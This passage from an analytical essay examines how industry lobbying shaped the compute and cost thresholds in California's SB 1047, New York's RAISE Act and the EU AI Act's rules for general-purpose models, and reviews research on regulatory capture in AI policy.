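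Startups' concerns shaped the bill's wording, but there is no sign that investors wrote it. The bill's author, Wiener (2024), wrote in a letter of May 20 that he was considering changes to the definition after meeting open-source developers, startups and academics. Transformer's *Wiener*, a report on a town hall event, records him announcing the cost requirement and saying, "We're not looking to cover startups". In a July 1 letter, *Response to inaccurate, inflammatory statements by Y Combinator & a16z*, he told the two startup investors, who were among the bill's main opponents, that the requirement was meant to spare startups. He also complained that neither firm had sent him a detailed proposal.

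They had a reasonable point about the Senate version, which would have imposed the full duties on a small company that caught up with the 2024 frontier years later. But a cost requirement goes further than needed to fix that problem, because it also exempts models B and C if Google makes them. The legislature could have exempted small companies instead. Zvi, a writer worried about AI risk, said in *SB 1047 Is Weakened* that the change "severely weakens" the bill.

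Another industry complaint led to a stricter bill. The June 5 version exempted developers from most duties if they certified, before training began, that their model would have no hazardous capabilities. The California Chamber of Commerce, which opposed the bill, objected that nobody can test a model that does not exist yet and called this a "catch-22". The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047* (2024), an analysis for a June 18 hearing, quotes the complaint. The committee agreed that the exemption made little sense and removed it, so every developer of a covered model would have to assess its risks.

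The committee also closed gaps that helped developers. The bill had excluded a "computing cluster" from the definition of a developer, so a company that trained models on its own cluster might have avoided the duties. A developer could have copied its model onto other hardware and claimed the copy was an exempt "derivative".

In August, Wiener added a second cost requirement. A company that fine-tuned somebody else's covered model would become responsible for the result only if it used at least 3 × 10^25 operations and spent more than $10 million. Writing for the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Calvin presented the change as protection for open-source developers (*SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*).

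AI companies had different interests on this point. The original developer kept any responsibility that did not fall on a fine-tuner, and the Assembly committee had already doubted that original developers could give such broad guarantees. It noted OpenAI's claim that fine-tuning on roughly 200,000 tokens starts to change a model's behaviour, whereas GPT-4 was reportedly trained on 13 trillion. A requirement that protected startups could therefore leave more responsibility with Meta, which releases models for others to modify.

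These concessions did not end the opposition. Y Combinator organised a letter that more than 140 companies signed, according to ITPro's *Lawmakers and startups lock horns over California AI legislation*. In August, OpenAI wrote that regulation should be left to the federal government (Fortune, 2024). Anthropic did get changes, and Wiener said he believed he had addressed the company's core concerns, according to *California weakens bill to prevent AI disasters before final vote* (Zeff, 2024). These changes reduced the state's power to hold developers accountable, and they came more than two months after the cost requirement, so Anthropic's requests are a better explanation for the weaker enforcement than for the narrower definition.

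Wiener said he had also rejected safety campaigners' proposals to license the training of large models. The committee's analysis opens with a June 2024 letter in which current and former employees of AI companies warned that the companies had "strong financial incentives to avoid effective oversight". In September, more than 100 current and former employees of leading developers asked Governor Gavin Newsom to sign the bill.

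Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on September 29, 2024. His *SB 1047 Veto Message* (Office of the Governor of California, 2024) objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, when smaller, specialised ones might be just as dangerous. The cost requirement had narrowed the bill in this way. But Newsom also complained that the bill applied strict standards to the most basic functions of a large system, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024). The first objection implies a broader bill and the second a less strict one, so they are a poor guide to what lobbying achieved.

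### New York's RAISE Act

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, and Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on December 19 after agreeing on amendments with legislators. Legislators introduced the amendments on January 6, 2026, and Hochul signed them on March 27, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

The original act covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and over $100 million to train, according to a client alert on JD Supra. It also covered models distilled from them at a cost of more than $5 million. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) notes that the act defined a large developer as one that had spent more than $5 million on a single frontier model and more than $100 million in total. The amendments kept only the compute threshold for models and defined large developers as those with revenue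 above $500 million.

| Hypothetical developer | Original act | Amended act |
|---|---|---|
| Spends $70 million training a model with 2 × 10^26 operations, and has $50 million in revenue | Not covered | Covered, with lighter duties |
| Spends $300 million training such a model, and has $100 million in revenue | All duties | Lighter duties |
| Spends $300 million training such a model and $10 million distilling it, and has $3 billion in revenue | All duties, for both models | All duties, for the larger model only |

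The amendments therefore brought some small developers under the law, reduced the duties of others and excluded distilled models. The first change extended the law's reach, so industry efforts to weaken the act do not explain all of the amendments.

Hochul's stated reason was that the bill imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The distillation clause did have this problem. *Statement of the Consultation for the Commission Guidelines* (2025), a comment on the EU's rules by the German research institute FIZ Karlsruhe, points out that the web increasingly contains text written by AI models. A developer that trains on web pages might therefore be training on the output of another company's model without intending to. Legislators could have limited the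 clause to deliberate distillation, but they deleted it. Even Maldonado, who wants to keep the frontier category small, lists distillation among the ways to reach high capability without a large training run.

The AI Alliance, a group that includes Meta and IBM, told New York legislators in June 2025 that the bill was unworkable. In November, a political fund backed by Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, announced that it would campaign against the act's sponsor, Alex Bores, in his run for Congress. On the other side, more than 150 parents asked Governor Hochul to sign the act unchanged. This evidence does not show who persuaded her. Legislators had also made concessions before the bill reached her. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations* reports that the original bill required outside audits and protected whistleblowers, and that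 neither provision survived.

### Whether the EU should regulate general-purpose models at all

The European Commission's first proposal for the AI Act, in April 2021, regulated AI according to its use and placed no duties on general-purpose models. In December 2022 the Council, which represents national governments, proposed extending some high-risk requirements to general-purpose systems. In June 2023 the European Parliament voted for duties on every developer of a "foundation model", however the model was used.

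France, Germany and Italy then tried to reverse this. In a joint paper of November 2023, they argued that the law should regulate applications and leave foundation models to codes of conduct, with no penalties at first. Under the compromise negotiators reached on 9 December, all general-purpose models would carry some duties, and those trained with more than 10^25 operations would normally carry heavier ones. The Commission said at the time that this threshold covered GPT-4 and probably Google's Gemini. Parliament's text would have required a small European developer to assess and reduce its model's risks, but the final Act mainly gave it documentation and copyright duties.

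TIME reported in June 2023 that OpenAI had given EU officials a paper arguing that its GPT-3 model was not in itself high-risk, and that the European Parliament's text of the EU's AI Act had dropped wording that would have treated such systems as high-risk. The same month, executives from more than 150 companies, including Siemens and Airbus, signed an open letter against Parliament's approach. The French developer Mistral, whose advisers included the former French digital minister Cédric O, wanted the law to regulate applications instead of models.

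The campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory counted 97 meetings about AI that senior Commission officials held in 2023, 84 of them with companies and trade associations. This is good evidence of unequal access, but it does not show which wording changed as a result.

Hacker, Engel and Mauer, who had no product to protect, had also argued that year for concentrating on high-risk applications, supporting the three governments' position. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, had lobbied for the opposite result. The governments' main request failed, as general-purpose models stayed in the Act with penalties attached, but they did get heavy duties limited to a much smaller group of developers.

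### Pressure on the 10^25 line

France and Germany returned to the subject in 2025, this time asking for a higher threshold to ease the burden on local firms, according to *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025). A threshold of 10^26 operations would remove the presumption of systemic risk from Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which was trained with roughly 4 × 10^25, and from any European model in the same range. The Commission could still designate such models as posing systemic risk.

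*Key concerns with the General-Purpose AI Guidelines under the EU AI Act*, an unsigned industry submission in the German parliament's lobby register, allows a more detailed comparison. It addresses an earlier draft of the guidelines that the Commission published in July 2025.

| Request | Result |
|---|---|
| Raise 10^25 to 10^26, ideally before 2 August 2025 | No change by early December 2026 |
| Stop adding the original model's compute to that of a company that modifies it | Granted: the Commission asks whether the modification used a third of the original compute |
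| Stop counting the compute used to generate synthetic data | Partly granted: the Commission does not count data that is publicly accessible |
| Accept robust estimates of compute | Granted: any method will do if the provider expects it to be accurate within 30% |
| Let developers use capability tests instead of compute | Not granted, though a provider can use test results in a rebuttal |

The request about modified models addressed a real problem. Under the draft, a small company could have crossed the 10^25 threshold by making a minor change to a model just below it, and might have had no way of learning how much compute the original model had used. The submission warns that companies might avoid small safety improvements for this reason. But the Commission's solution also benefited the industry by leaving a gap. If one company modifies another's model that is just under the threshold,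 their combined compute can pass 10^25 without either having to notify the Commission.

Other organisations may have made the same requests, so the table cannot show that this submission caused the changes. FIZ Karlsruhe, which does not sell AI models, also opposed relying on compute, though it was objecting to the much lower threshold for classifying a model as general-purpose. It expected developers to optimise their models to stay just under any compute threshold. It preferred benchmarks, partly because a developer that deliberately scored badly would make its product look weak to customers. That argument is sensible for published scores, but a company could still give regulators lower results than it shows its buyers.

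Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI researcher who had endorsed SB 1047, also supported revising the 10^25 threshold and including a rebuttal mechanism, according to Bertuzzi. This makes it harder to dismiss the idea as a favour to Mistral, although he did not necessarily support the figure that industry wanted. Erben and colleagues had also recommended 10^26 in their study for the Commission. The argument that the threshold is out of date therefore has independent support, while the argument that local firms need relief is about industrial policy. A drafter who accepts the first argument could raise the threshold and add a capability test for smaller models, which would not suit every firm that asked for the change.

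Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that as of April 2026 the Commission still had not committed to an update. Two large governments and much of the industry have so far failed to change the text on this point.

### Research on regulatory capture

The most direct study of capture in AI policy is *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024), by Kevin Wei, Carson Ezell, Nick Gabrieli and Chinmay Deshpande. They interviewed 17 AI policy experts about how industry influences American rules. Fifteen mentioned agenda-setting, meaning influence over which problems and solutions policymakers consider. Thirteen mentioned advocacy, which includes lobbying, and ten mentioned influence over academic research. The experts worried mainly that capture would lead to no regulation, weak regulation or rules that favoured some goals too heavily.

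Seventeen interviews can record what informed people believe, but they cannot establish how often companies get what they want. The study does show a weakness in comparing drafts. Agenda-setting happens largely before a draft exists, so comparing drafts reveals the $100 million cost requirement but would miss the influence of a company that had persuaded legislators years earlier to think about danger in terms of training compute.

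Some critics also fear another kind of capture, in which large companies welcome rules that their smaller rivals cannot afford. The Chamber of Progress, a technology trade group, made this argument against SB 1047, claiming that the bill's treatment of derivative models would entrench the largest developers. The bill's cost requirement weakens that claim because it spared companies with small training budgets. The claim would be stronger against a law that made every developer pay for audits regardless of revenue.

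Lists of supporters and opponents also need care. The Assembly committee's list of SB 1047's opponents includes the Flasher Barricade Association, a trade group for traffic-barrier companies that had no obvious stake in the definition of a covered model. Its inclusion probably reflects the Chamber of Commerce's ability to gather signatures more than the bill's likely effects. A dated letter that asks for specific wording is much better evidence.
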